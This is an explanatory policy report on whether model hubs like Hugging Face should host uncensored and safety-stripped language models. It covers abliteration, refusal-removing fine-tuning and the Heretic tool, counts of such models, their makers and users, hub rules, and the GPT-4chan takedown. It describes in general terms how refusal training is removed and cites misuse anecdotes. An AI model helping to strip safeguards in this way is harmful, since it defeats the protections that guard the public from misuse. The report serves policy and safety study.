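# Whether model hubs should host uncensored and safety-stripped AI models

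## What are uncensored and safety-stripped models, and what does a model hub do?

An uncensored model is an AI model built or altered to refuse few or no requests. The best-studied ones are language models, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They usually start from a model that a company such as Meta or Alibaba has released for anyone to download. Someone removes the refusals and posts the result on a public website, where others can download it. The main such website is Hugging Face.

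### Weights and refusals

A language model consists mostly of weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns a question into an answer. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* compares them to the knobs and dials of a machine. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the range of access that developers choose to give. Some models never leave the company. The public can use others only through an app or a connection that lets outside software send them requests. Some companies also let customers train a version further while the weights stay on the company's computers. An open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1, has weights that anyone can download, run and alter. People often call these models "open source", but this is imprecise because most developers don't release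 the training code and data.

After a model's main training, developers train it further on human judgments of good and bad answers. Part of this work, called refusal training, teaches the model to decline certain requests. NPR reports that some harmful requests still get through, while users complain that the same chatbots refuse innocent ones. OpenAI has since moved away from flat refusals in its chatbots. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes the newer training, which rewards a model for helping as far as it safely can, so a borderline question may get a partial answer that leaves out the dangerous detail. A stock model is an open-weight model as its developer released it, with its refusals in place.

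When a company runs a model as a service, users can only send it text and receive text back. The company can put separate filters around the model, watch for abuse and correct a weakness for everybody at once. Users can still attempt a jailbreak, which is a prompt worded to trick the model into answering, but a jailbreak doesn't change the weights, and the company can block it once it notices. When users download a model instead, they get it without the company's filters, the developer cannot see what they ask, and the refusals are part of a file they can edit. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) distinguishes uncensoring from jailbreaking because uncensoring permanently changes the weights, and one person can make a change that thousands then copy. Bengio and colleagues point out that once the weights are public, nobody can pull back the copies already made.

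Closed models can also lose their protections. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers removed protections from a closed model through its developer's own service for customised training. But the company can shut that service or change its rules, whereas nobody can undo the stripping of a public model. Stripping a public model is also far cheaper. The same paper cites a team that removed the safety training of a large Llama 2 model for less than $200 of computing.

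### The kinds of uncensored model

Makers of "uncensored" models chose that word themselves, and they use it for several different things. "Safety-stripped" is a narrower term for a stock model that someone has modified to remove or weaken its refusals. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a survey by the security research company 10a Labs, counted about 3,500 original uncensored models on Hugging Face by March 2026.

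Many of these models are made by abliteration, editing a model's weights to suppress refusal without retraining it. The technique grew out of *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), which found that refusal in 13 open chat models depended largely on one internal feature. However, later research, which *Minionese* (2026) summarises, has found that many different features can produce a refusal.

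Other makers fine-tune a model, which means training it further on new examples. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of uncensored models in cybercrime, distinguishes two kinds of fine-tuning by the examples used. In the first, the maker removes refusals and other material that reflects ethical norms from ordinary training data, so the model learns to answer any request. In the second, the maker trains the model on harmful material to make it better at producing such material.

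GPT-4chan is a notorious early example of a model trained on harmful material, described in detail in *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023). In 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a Swiss machine learning researcher and YouTuber, took an existing open model and trained it on more than 130 million posts from the "politically incorrect" board of the forum 4chan. He used the model to run a chatbot that posted more than 30,000 times on the same board, and he uploaded the model to Hugging Face. People who prompted it with harmless text got racial slurs and antisemitic conspiracy theories back. The complaint against GPT-4chan was about the material Kilcher had trained it on, and would have been much the same whether or not the original model had been trained to refuse harmful requests.

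Some models serve a single purpose, and sexual role-play is the clearest example. The most popular sexual role-play project that 10a Labs found on GitHub, a code-sharing site, ran on a model fine-tuned specifically for explicit content. The hacking and malware tools in the survey were mostly conventional applications built on general-purpose uncensored models. Their developers supplied the malicious part through instructions, connections to other software and the design of the interface. Searching for dangerous models by looking for the label "hacking" would therefore miss much of what hackers use. The general-purpose models are dual-use, meaning they are useful for both legitimate and harmful purposes.

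Merging and repackaging further increase the number of uncensored models. Makers merge an uncensored model with another model, often to improve its reasoning. Other users, often people who had no part in the uncensoring, compress or convert models so that they run on an ordinary computer. This repackaging doesn't change which requests a model refuses.

These categories overlap, and a file's name doesn't guarantee how the model will behave. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* tested 20 modified models and a set of unmodified ones on unsafe requests. The unmodified models complied with 19.2% of the requests on average, and the modified models with 80.0%. The difference is large, but unmodified models still answer some requests they should refuse, and models advertised as refusing nothing sometimes refuse.

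### Removing a refusal and adding a capability

Removing refusals changes which requests a model will carry out, without adding to its knowledge. A stripped model has roughly the same knowledge as its stock version and is about as good at chemistry, code or prose.

Removing a model's refusals is a separate step from making it more capable of harm, as OpenAI showed in a test of gpt-oss, its open-weight model family. Before releasing it, the company wanted to know the worst that outsiders could make of it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes how researchers first trained the model to comply with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, while its performance held up on benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of hard science questions. The researchers then used separate training to try to make it more dangerous, giving it practice with web browsing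 for biology and with hacking exercises for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger model still fell short of the level that the company classes as "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in hacking. OpenAI was judging its own product, and open-weight models have improved since, so the result should not reassure anyone about later models.

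*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) measured the dangerous abilities available to users of two model families, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, before and after the safeguards were removed. The difference was greater in the larger models. This is what one would expect if removing safeguards exposes abilities rather than creating them, because a larger model has more abilities to expose. The paper also found that fine-tuning a model to stop refusing could make its answers worse, while editing the refusals out did not.

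Some evidence suggests that a stripped model still represents harmful requests as harmful. *Minionese* describes research that found separate internal features for recognising harm and for refusing, and that a jailbroken model could still represent a request as harmful while answering it.

A safety-stripped model can give users answers that the stock model would refuse to give, but the quality of those answers is limited by what the model could already do. A weak model is still weak after stripping. Because refusals are easy to remove, some developers now filter dangerous material out of the training data, so that anyone who wants that knowledge has to get it from somewhere else. Bengio and colleagues cite a finding that such filtering can resist harmful retraining ten times more effectively than defences added afterwards, though it may also reduce useful abilities.

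Abliteration only removes a model's safeguards, while training on malware or extremist posts adds harmful capabilities, or is at least meant to. Merging models may also add them. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) reports numerous open-weight models that were trained to perform harmful tasks and others that had their safeguards disabled.

### What a model hub does

A model hub is a website where users upload and download models. Hugging Face is the largest, ModelScope is a Chinese counterpart, and Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer, has a library that works as a hub. Gorwa and Veale treat uploading by outsiders as the defining feature. This makes a hub similar to YouTube or GitHub, but the models users upload can themselves produce new content indefinitely.

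Storing files is the least important thing a model hub does. Before hubs existed, researchers posted models wherever they liked, and Hugging Face staff recall that it was hard to find the right one or get it working. Hugging Face now hosts over three million models, according to its *Hub documentation*, and in a collection that large, a file is useless if nobody can find it. The site therefore offers services around each file, and a hub could withdraw most of them one at a time.

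| Service | What the user gets | If the hub withdrew only this |
|---|---|---|
| Storage and download | The weights themselves | The model would be gone from this hub, though copies elsewhere would remain |
| Search and rankings | A way to find the model, in a list that opens with whatever is trending | Anyone with a link could still download it |
| Model page | A description, test results and a discussion board | The file would remain, with less help in choosing and using it |
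| Demonstration | A box on the page, or a small app, for trying the model in a browser | Users would have to run the model to try it |
| Running the model | Answers over the internet from the hub's computers or a partner company's | Users would need a computer of their own, or a rented one |

Gating narrows access to a model. On Hugging Face, the uploader decides whether others must request access. Hugging Face's *Gated datasets* describes a similar system for training datasets, in which users share their contact details and accept the owner's terms. Because each uploader makes this choice, third parties who post their own versions of a model do not necessarily require the login that the original developer did, as *Uncensored AI in the Wild* notes. Labels are a milder measure than gating. Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* explains that the "Not For All Audiences" label is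 meant to spare people violent or sexual content they did not ask for.

The GPT-4chan case shows how a hub can make these choices separately. Three days after the upload, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, wrote that he did not support the experiment but that the model could stay if Kilcher added warnings and switched off the demonstration and the one-click deployment. The hub would then have kept storing the model but made it harder for casual visitors to use. The staff later decided to block access altogether. The site's current rules, as recorded in ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, list unranking, labelling and disabling access as separate actions.

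The convenience services may matter more than the storage. 10a Labs found that the number of new applications built on uncensored models began rising quickly in mid-2025, as Ollama's library matured and some months before the sharpest rise in the number of models. The timing proves little on its own, but it fits the idea that people use what is easy to install. Few companies ran uncensored models for others at the time of the only available count. In October 2025, *Uncensored AI in the Wild* found one uncensored model among the 529 on OpenRouter, a large service that passes users' requests to models hosted by many companies.

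### The question

Whether hubs should host uncensored models needs to be considered separately for different kinds of model and different kinds of hosting. A general model that has only had its refusals removed raises different issues from one trained on extremist posts or one made for sexual role-play. Keeping a file available to people who look for it is also different from putting it on a trending list or paying for the computers that run it.

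Whether a hub should host a model also depends on what would happen if it didn't. Bengio and colleagues describe judging an open release by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose, and they warn that small additions can accumulate into a large one. For a hub, the equivalent is counterfactual harm, meaning harm that would not have happened if the hub had not hosted the model. If Hugging Face took a model down, some people would find a copy on another site, some would remove the safeguards from the original model themselves, some would use a jailbreak instead, and some would give up. Benefits should be measured the same way, since a researcher who can easily make the model herself loses little when a hub removes it. So the question is which uncensored models a hub should carry, which of its services it should extend to them, and how much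 harm and benefit each service adds compared with what people would do without it.

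## How many of these models are there, and who makes and uses them?

Hugging Face hosts about 3,500 original uncensored models, and 10a Labs had counted more than twice as many repackaged copies by March 2026. Together they are a small part of the site. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* found 8,608 uncensored models and copies in September 2025, when Hugging Face had more than two million models. About a thousand accounts make the originals, and three make half of the copies. Researchers know far less about the users, because anyone who downloads a model can run it privately.

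### The 10a Labs survey

10a Labs searched Hugging Face for models published between January 2024 and early March 2026. It used 55 search terms, some of them Chinese or Japanese, and went through everything that 15 prolific makers had posted. It found 17,727 candidate repositories (a repository is a folder on the site that usually holds one model). OpenAI's GPT-5 sorted the candidates in a single pass and rejected about 30% as false matches. The remaining 12,360 consisted of 3,471 originals, 8,164 compressed copies, 547 merged models and 178 datasets of harmful training material.

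Nobody checked GPT-5's decisions by hand, and 10a Labs acknowledges that it doesn't know how many of the 12,360 are mistakes or how many uncensored models the search missed. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* offers a rough comparison. It used an older model, Llama 3.3, to judge from written descriptions whether models were uncensored, and Llama was right about 85% of the time. GPT-5 is a stronger model and probably did better, but the exact totals are less reliable than the overall picture. The survey also left out ModelScope, private repositories and files that people share directly.

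### Why the counts differ

There are several other counts. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* searched repository names, tags and descriptions for words such as "uncensored", "unfiltered" and "roleplay". This kind of search can miss models whose makers don't advertise what they have done. It can also include role-play models whose safeguards nobody has removed.

*Consiglieres in the Shadow* tried to get around the labelling problem. The researchers collected 17,104 models and mapped which models and datasets each had come from. They trained a classifier on 1,218 models known to be uncensored and an equal number with safety training, then used it to classify the rest from these links. For instance, an uncensored model trained further on toxic material is probably still uncensored, even if its page doesn't mention it. The classifier was right almost 99% of the time on models with known labels, compared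 with 74% for simple keyword matching. It identified 11,598 uncensored models.

However, the study counts any model without safeguards as uncensored, including models that never had any. The most downloaded model it counts, with nearly 20 million downloads, is Mistral-7B-v0.1, an unmodified model from the French company Mistral, so a hub that removed every safety-stripped model would still host it.

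NPR found over 6,000 models listed as abliterated on Hugging Face in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) puts the number tagged "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic" at more than 6,500 in July 2026.

| Source | Counted up to | What it counted | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | Original uncensored models | 3,471 |
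| 10a Labs | March 2026 | Originals, copies, merges and harmful datasets | 12,360 |
| *Uncensored AI in the Wild* | September 2025 | Language models matching certain keywords, copies included | 8,608 |
| *Consiglieres in the Shadow* | July 2025 | Language models without safeguards, including copies and some stock models | 11,598 |
| NPR | May 2026 | Models listed as abliterated | over 6,000 |
| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | Models with any of three tags | over 6,500 |

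The counts differ mostly because some include copies. About three quarters of the models in *Consiglieres in the Shadow* are compressed versions of other models, and without them its total falls to about 2,950. The comparable 10a Labs figure, which covers originals and merges, is about 4,000, but it dates from about eight months later. Given how fast makers were adding models, the two studies roughly agree. NPR's 6,000 almost certainly includes copies too, since 10a Labs had found only 3,471 originals of every kind two months earlier. Stokel-Walker's figure is well below the 10a Labs total, probably because many uploaders don't use those tags.

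In spring 2026, Hugging Face hosted perhaps 3,000 to 4,000 distinct uncensored models. A moderator who wanted to deal with all of them would have had to go through about 12,000 repositories.

How much less often these models refuse depends on the test. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, modified models complied with 80.0% of unsafe requests and unmodified ones with 19.2%, as noted earlier. People still quote the preprint's figures, which were 74.1% and 18.8%. The study used 50 requests, and GPT-5 judged the answers. The author checked a sample of 300 by hand and agreed with GPT-5 on nearly all of them. Some of the requests concern matters that Chinese law restricts, such as "social stability", so the compliance rate isn't purely a measure of danger. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* tested 84 uncensored models and 22 others on 55 harmful requests. The uncensored models answered 69% without refusing,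 and the others 23%.

*Guardrails Under Test*, an article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, cautions that abliterating the largest models is an uncertain process and can make them perform worse. So some of the thousands of repositories probably hold damaged models that few people would want to use.

### The makers

10a Labs counted at least 1,055 accounts that had made an uncensored model. Of these, 61% had published only one, while the 22 most active made 31% of the original uncensored models. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* concludes from account names that most belong to individuals or small teams. A few belong to companies, such as WhiteRabbitNeo, which has uploaded several series of models for offensive cybersecurity (attacking computer systems, either to test them or to break in).

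The makers' tags and descriptions suggest what they intend the models for. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* counted 5,056 models advertised for uncensored content in general, 3,446 for sexual or dark role-play, and 2,369 for adult storytelling. Only 413 were advertised for offensive cybersecurity and 390 for medical advice or anatomy. A model could be counted in more than one category. The study calls all of these "malicious functionalities", which seems a strange description of a model that answers medical questions.

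Production jumped after the release of Heretic, a free tool that automates abliteration, in November 2025. Before then, makers had to understand how language models work internally. Heretic, developed by Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, made abliteration possible for beginners. 10a Labs counted about 89 new originals a month in the 22 months before Heretic and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after. In November 2025, 132 new models were made with Heretic, more than half of that month's total. The number of makers grew from about 640 to 1,055. About 49% of Heretic users stopped after one model, compared with 69–75% of those who used fine-tuning.

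Heretic may not explain the whole rise. It accounted for 54% of new originals in early 2026, which leaves roughly 150 a month, still well above the old average of 89. Some of those may be Heretic models too, since 10a Labs couldn't identify the method used for 21% of the originals. New stock models also tend to lead to many uncensored versions. But *Uncensored AI in the Wild* found that growth had been slowing in the summer before Heretic appeared, so the jump is hard to attribute to an existing trend.

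The stock models that makers start from have changed as well. The share of new uncensored repositories derived from Chinese models rose from 1% in the first quarter of 2024 to 55% in the second quarter of 2025. It has stayed between 43% and 51% since then. Alibaba's Qwen models make up 80% of the Chinese total, and Meta's Llama is the most common Western starting point. 10a Labs attributes the shift to availability, since Qwen is popular with everyone who works on open-weight models. Individual makers' habits support this explanation, since the account huihui-ai takes 61% of its starting models from Chinese developers, but two other leading makers still work mainly on Western ones. So even if American developers made their models much harder to strip, or stopped releasing them, makers would have plenty of others to work on.

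### The repackagers

Only 24% of the makers that 10a Labs identified also repackage models. At least 1,011 accounts do some repackaging, but three of those accounts produced 52% of all the copies.

The largest repackager, mradermacher, posted 2,905 copies and takes requests from the public for models in a convenient format. Another, Triangle104, chose models with words such as "uncensored" in their descriptions and posted 936. The third, RichardErkhov, posted 364 among more than 26,000 models of all kinds, so it doesn't seem to focus on uncensored models. The repackagers copy models that are already public, and 10a Labs saw no sign that they coordinate with the makers.

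Each original has 2.4 copies on average, but the number varies widely. Other accounts have made about 1,800 copies of huihui-ai's 192 originals. Triangle104's account has since disappeared from Hugging Face, though copies of a model can remain after the original is removed.

Downloads are just as concentrated. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* found that five accounts served 60.6% of all downloads of uncensored models, and mradermacher alone served 21.5%. A hub could therefore make these models considerably harder to get by acting against a handful of accounts, at least until others replaced them.

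### What people build with them

10a Labs also searched GitHub for software that uses, recommends or defaults to an uncensored model, and found 1,643 projects. Chatbots made up 37%, cybersecurity tools 16% and document-processing programs another 16%. Sexual role-play and storytelling accounted for 92 projects, or about 6%, and nine projects were dedicated malware generators. The rest included coding tools and specialised programs.

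10a Labs classed 411 of the projects, or 25%, as explicitly malicious, meaning they were designed for hacking, fraud, malware or "content that specifically exploits the absence of safety guardrails", a phrase broad enough to cover erotic fiction. It classed the other 75% as ambiguous, because they could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. It had no category for harmless projects, so a program that summarises documents counts as ambiguous if it runs on an uncensored model. Choosing such a model is a deliberate decision, as 10a Labs argues, but people may choose one merely because other models annoy them with needless refusals.

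*Consiglieres in the Shadow* found a much lower share of malicious projects on GitHub. Two reviewers examined 1,045 repositories by hand and identified 229 that ran on uncensored models. They judged 14 of these (about 6%) malicious. All 14 were for role-play or storytelling, including one that imitated Hitler, and the reviewers thought most of the rest had benign purposes. The study is older than the one by 10a Labs and searched only for model names. 10a Labs also searched for kinds of application, which may have turned up more hacking tools. The percentages describe only the projects that each search found, and many of those projects may have hardly any users.

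New projects on GitHub rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. The rise began before the surge in new models, so 10a Labs attributes it to easier installation. Someone writing a chatbot needs a model that runs on other people's computers with little setup. The easiest to use are compressed models in a library such as Ollama's, which a program can download automatically.

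The choice of models supports the same conclusion. Dolphin, an uncensored family readily available through Ollama, is used in 30% of the projects. Models from huihui-ai, one of the most prolific makers, are used in 109 projects, or about 7%, though these include some of the most popular projects. Ollama appears in the instructions of 43% of the projects, and direct downloads from Hugging Face in only 14%. However, the survey stopped about four months after Heretic's release, and developers may need longer than that to build something on a new model.

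*Uncensored AI in the Wild* probably greatly understates the share of downloads that go to compressed models. It found that they made up nearly half of its repositories but received only 10.1% of the downloads, which would suggest that most people preferred the full-sized originals. But the study relied on labels and counted unlabelled files as uncompressed. Its own figures give twice that share of downloads to mradermacher, which mainly repackages models in compressed form.

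### Companies that sell access

Some businesses run uncensored models on their own computers and charge for access. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* identified 52 such websites, of which 37 offered sexual role-play and 10 offered help with hacking or malicious code. Most of the 52 also let customers choose an ordinary model. Muah.AI, a role-play site with over 14,000 active users, charged $19.99 to $99.99 a month. It had renamed two Dolphin models, which hid their origin from customers. The researchers also searched three underground forums and found 32 listings about uncensored models. About two thirds of the listings promoted applications, and the rest were guides by experienced users on how to build one.

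Venice.ai is the most developed business that 10a Labs describes. It sells access to 144 models, including Claude, Gemini and several uncensored ones. Venice paid Dolphin's creator to make an uncensored version of a Mistral model. This version reportedly refuses only 2.2% of requests, and hobbyists then posted 73 repackaged copies of it on Hugging Face. Venice also sells a model made with Heretic. Commercial and amateur suppliers thus depend on each other, and a hub that restricted the repackagers would affect both.

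A newer company, abliteration.ai, aims at professional customers. Its website, *Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway*, lists red teams (people who attack a system in order to test it), trust and safety departments, AI researchers and defence contractors. At the end of August 2026 it launched a version of GLM-5.3 with the refusals removed. The Chinese company Z.ai had released the original open-weight model that month. 商傳媒's *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes the modified version as a product for offensive cybersecurity and testing AI agents. Abliteration.ai's models still will not write sexual material about children or text about self-harm. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, objected that a US company was selling dangerous capabilities with no oversight.

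This market seems to have grown quickly. A year after *Uncensored AI in the Wild* found a single uncensored model on OpenRouter, the reseller AllModels was advertising a service devoted to such models. Its *Abliterated Model Router* offers safety-stripped versions of DeepSeek and GLM models and passes each request to one of several companies that run them. These services matter most for the largest models, which don't fit on a home computer. Customers don't need to visit a hub, although the company that runs the model may have downloaded it from one.

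### Use in private

Nobody knows what most people do with the models they download, which NPR notes work without an internet connection. Hugging Face can count downloads, but this doesn't show how many people use a model, because someone who runs it on rented computers may download it afresh each time and a company that serves thousands of customers may download it once. The site doesn't publish figures per user. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* recorded 43.1 million downloads for its 8,608 repositories, a little more than the 38.4 million for a single popular stock model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but it could get no figures for about a tenth of the repositories.

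The remaining evidence about how people use these models is mostly anecdotal. NPR found people on X who said they had made pornography with abliterated models. A member of a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on Trump Tower, and a user of a cybercrime forum recommended Heretic to someone who wanted to make scam calls. NPR's interviewees also mentioned legitimate uses, such as police simulating terrorist attacks. None of these anecdotes shows how common such uses are, or whether the people involved could have done the same things without a model hub.

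Companies that run the models are in a better position to find out, because every request passes through their computers. But privacy is part of what they sell, and abliteration.ai advertises that it retains nothing by default.

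## What do the hubs allow and remove today?

Hugging Face lets users upload safety-stripped models. It bans hate speech, malware and sexual images made without consent, among other things, but it has no stated ban on removing a model's refusals. Researchers who have studied the rules of GitHub and Civitai, a site for image models, don't describe such a ban on either site. In practice, Hugging Face has blocked at least one model that no written rule covered and left up many that its rules clearly forbid.

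### Hugging Face's written policy

The current content policy is dated 10 April 2025. ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms, last captured it on 21 October 2026 and has recorded no change.

The policy quoted in ConductAtlas' *Restricted Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy* bans users from uploading hate speech, harassment, terrorist content, or content that glorifies violence or suffering, and from publishing other people's private information. It bans all sexual content involving minors, and other sexual content if someone uses it for harassment or creates it without explicit consent. Pornography is otherwise allowed, which helps to explain the thousands of role-play models on the site.

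A second group of bans concerns security. ConductAtlas' *Platform Abuse and Security Violations* quotes one on content designed to "gain unauthorized access to systems or devices" and another on content that "attempts to transmit or generate malicious code". Both could apply to some uncensored models, but it is hard to say which. A virus hidden in a model file breaks the rules. A model advertised for breaking into computers probably does too, and Stokel-Walker reports that Hugging Face has removed one model marketed for cyberattacks. A general model that will write malware on request is a harder case, because its maker may not have intended this and some stock models will do the same.

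Hugging Face scans for malicious code. According to eSafety's *Hugging Face*, a guide by Australia's online safety regulator, the site works with Protect AI and shows users the results before they download anything. These scans protect users from malicious files but don't test what a model would write.

None of these clauses mentions refusals or safety training, and neither did any of the 18 entries in the August 2023 version of the list, which Gorwa and Veale reproduce. The closest entry banned proxies designed to get around a service provider's restrictions, and the current wording shows that this means network tools such as Tor, which hide where a connection comes from. The 2023 list also banned content that "promotes high-risk activities", including weapons development and self-harm, but a model that answers a question about weapons isn't obviously promoting them.

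Many of Hugging Face's rules are based on consent. *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023) applies the principle both to what users see and to how the site represents people's identities and expressions. Visitors have to click through a warning before they see a page labeled "Not For All Audiences", and the rules ban sexual images of people who haven't agreed to them. Consent is much less help with a safety-stripped language model, because the user has chosen the model and it doesn't depict anybody. If the user writes a scam with it, the victim didn't consent to that, but the policy is concerned with consent to being shown or represented.

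Hugging Face could remove every safety-stripped model it hosts without adding a specific rule against them. ConductAtlas' *Discretionary ML-Related Content Moderation* quotes a clause that lets the company moderate other types of content as machine learning develops. Hugging Face's *Terms of Service* (2022) allow it to remove anything at its sole discretion if it has a concern. A clause for Australian users also tells uploaders to minimise the risk that others will use their content to generate child abuse or pro-terror material. The models remain available either because the company has decided to keep them or because its staff haven't reviewed them.

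### How Hugging Face acts on a complaint

According to ConductAtlas' *Account Suspension and Termination Authority*, the staff can unrank, label or disable a model, ask the uploader to change it, restrict interactions, or suspend or close the uploader's account. An uploader who disagrees can complain by email, but the company sets no deadline for its decision.

In 2023 Hugging Face described a similar range of measures for models that users had flagged as high risk. It would consider making a model less visible, asking the owner to turn on gating or make the model private, or disabling it. The requests to owners fit the company's general wish to have users and uploaders settle things between themselves.

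The process normally starts with a report. Hugging Face's *Moderation* explains that reporting a model opens a public discussion on its page, where the reporter gives a reason such as an ethical or legal issue. This is a sensible way to deal with a badly documented dataset, but it probably does little about uncensored models, because most visitors to their pages want them uncensored and have no reason to complain. The people who might be harmed by a model are unlikely to see its page.

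### The other hubs

Gorwa and Veale compared 11 model hubs in November 2023. All had a content policy except Modelplace.AI, a site for computer vision models, and Shoggoth Systems, a peer-to-peer network. Only Hugging Face and GitHub had rules that explicitly covered more than a model's outputs and uses. The survey didn't include ModelScope or Ollama's library, and at least one hub it did include, Civitai, has since changed its rules.

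| Hub | What its known rules cover | Position on refusal-free models |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (2025) | Hate, harassment, terrorism, malicious code, sexual content without consent or involving minors | No stated ban; hosts thousands |
| GitHub (2023) | Obscene content, sexual exploitation, use of GitHub's servers to deliver malware in active attacks | Gorwa and Veale describe no rule |
| Civitai (2023, tightened in 2025) | Sexual violence, child abuse imagery, hate, models of real people | Gorwa and Veale describe no rule; the site hosts image models |
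| Kaggle (2023) | Has a content policy, but not one explicitly about models themselves | Not known |
| Ollama library | Not in the survey | Carries the uncensored Dolphin models |
| ModelScope | Not in the survey | Not known |

"Not known" doesn't mean that Kaggle or ModelScope has no rule. As for Ollama, whatever its written terms are, it evidently tolerates uncensored models.

The hubs' existing rules cover subject matter, such as sexual images or malware, or the people a model depicts. A Civitai moderator would want to know whether an image model imitates an actress, but wouldn't much care whether someone had removed its safety filter. This makes sense for a site devoted to pictures. Such rules fit a general-purpose language model poorly, since it has no particular subject and depicts no one.

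Civitai's 2023 review policy also relied on uploaders' honesty. It said that a human moderator would review new images from any model "marked as representing" a real person or a minor, but uploaders did the marking. Gorwa and Veale doubt that anyone planning to make abusive images would volunteer for review. The site later banned models of real people, and 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* attributes the ban to pressure from payment processors.

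GitHub's record is uneven too. In 2019 it removed copies of DeepNude, a program that made fake nude images of women from photographs, citing its ban on obscene content. Gorwa and Veale still found several imitations on the site in autumn 2023. GitHub had been more lenient with a popular face-swapping program, which people used for satire as well as abuse. It appears to have limited downloads to logged-in users in 2018 and to have dropped that restriction the following year.

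### Why models are harder to moderate than posts

A moderator can usually tell whether a post or picture breaks a rule by looking at it, but a model offers much less to look at. Gorwa and Veale give two main reasons why models are harder to moderate.

A model contains material that nobody can see by opening its file. Language models memorise some of the text they learn from. GPT-J, which Kilcher used to build GPT-4chan, had memorised at least 1% of its training data. A model can also combine scattered pieces of its training data into something that never appeared there as a whole, such as a profile of a private person drawn from several websites. Gorwa and Veale call this semantic reconstruction. A hub often doesn't have the training data, and reading it wouldn't necessarily reveal what the model could assemble from it.

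The other reason is that a model is a tool, which one person may use to produce offensive posts and another to build a filter against them. So moderators have to think about how a model is used. Gorwa and Veale write that moderators can judge a model by what its maker intends, by what people have done with it, or by what people could do with it. They compare these approaches to the legal standards of intent, knowledge and strict liability.

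Judging a model by intention is easiest, because a moderator can read the title and description, but a moderator learns almost nothing from a description that says only that the model is uncensored. Finding out what people have done with a model means following events outside the site, and finding out what they could do with it means testing it. Hugging Face's policy mixes these approaches. In the 2023 list, some entries covered content "designed" or "created" for a purpose, while others covered content that harms people.

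Hubs would often rather make a model harder to use than remove it. They can withdraw its demonstration or one-click deployment, or gate the model. Gorwa and Veale found hubs reluctant to act against any model with a possible good use. They are sceptical of gating that relies on users' contact details, because hubs don't verify those details, and suggest it could amount to "friction theatre".

### The GPT-4chan decision

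Hugging Face tried nearly all of these measures on GPT-4chan, one after another. When Kilcher uploaded the model in June 2022, the company's terms of service gave it a general power to remove content, but it had no content policy. The staff worked out what to do largely in public, on the model's discussion page.

KCramer, in *Decision to Post*, accepted that there might be reasons to build such a model but asked why Kilcher had let it post on 4chan unfiltered. A doctor and safety researcher posting as LaurenOR was concerned that anyone could now download the model. LaurenOR, apparently the Lauren Oakden-Rayner whom The Gradient credits with an early public warning about it, suggested copying the way medical researchers share sensitive data. Applicants for such data register, describe their project and sign an agreement, and for one collection they must first pass a course in research ethics.

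Kilcher asked for a concrete example of harm that GPT-4chan made possible but that other free models, or a simple database of swear words, did not. Nobody in the thread gave one. The best answer came from a user who argued that the model was exceptionally prone to producing abuse, and that someone with the model file could generate and post it on a scale that the demonstration box would never allow.

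Delangue first decided to keep the model but not its demonstration, because he thought researchers could learn from how a model trained on such data behaved. The model had also beaten GPT-J and GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models give truthful answers, which raised doubts about the test. He also hoped the model might help researchers study parts of the web that already end up in training data. Users objected that the model file was the real danger and that people had downloaded it over a thousand times. Hugging Face then rushed out a gating feature it had been working on and turned it on for GPT-4chan.

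Soon afterwards nobody could download the model. Kilcher, posting as ykilcher in *Conditions for availability*, offered to accept any warning, registration or other condition the company wanted, but argued against a ban on all experiments with people. A member of staff explained that the team had considered reproducible research, working with the developer, and the spread of sexism, racism and similar content. They had first tried working with Kilcher, but when time ran out they decided the harm outweighed the research.

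The staff later made the block indefinite. They accepted that researchers had an interest in the model but could find no licence or gating system that would ensure people used it only for research. They told Kilcher not to link to another download from the page. They also admitted it was a mistake not to ask him to wait when he contacted them a few weeks before the release.

If Hugging Face applied that reasoning generally, it would have to block almost every safety-stripped model, because no gating system can guarantee that everyone who downloads a file is a researcher, or that a researcher will use it responsibly. The company has never done so, and there are reasons to treat GPT-4chan differently. Kilcher trained it on abusive posts and then used it to flood a forum, in front of a large audience, whereas most stripped models have no such history. The decision is also a weak precedent because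 a small staff made it in a hurry, before they had any rules to apply.

The company's first content policy, in August 2022, set clear standards for comments but only invited public discussion about models and datasets. In June 2023 the company replaced it with a single list of rules for everything on the site.

### Uneven enforcement

A few months after that change, Hugging Face removed models that generated audio of Xi Jinping, China's leader, singing. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* found that the site still hosted models that did essentially the same with Joe Biden, then the US president. A Hugging Face co-founder who removed one of the Xi models said that making models for "political purposes" violated the terms of separate underlying software, and that impersonation without consent violated Hugging Face's own terms.

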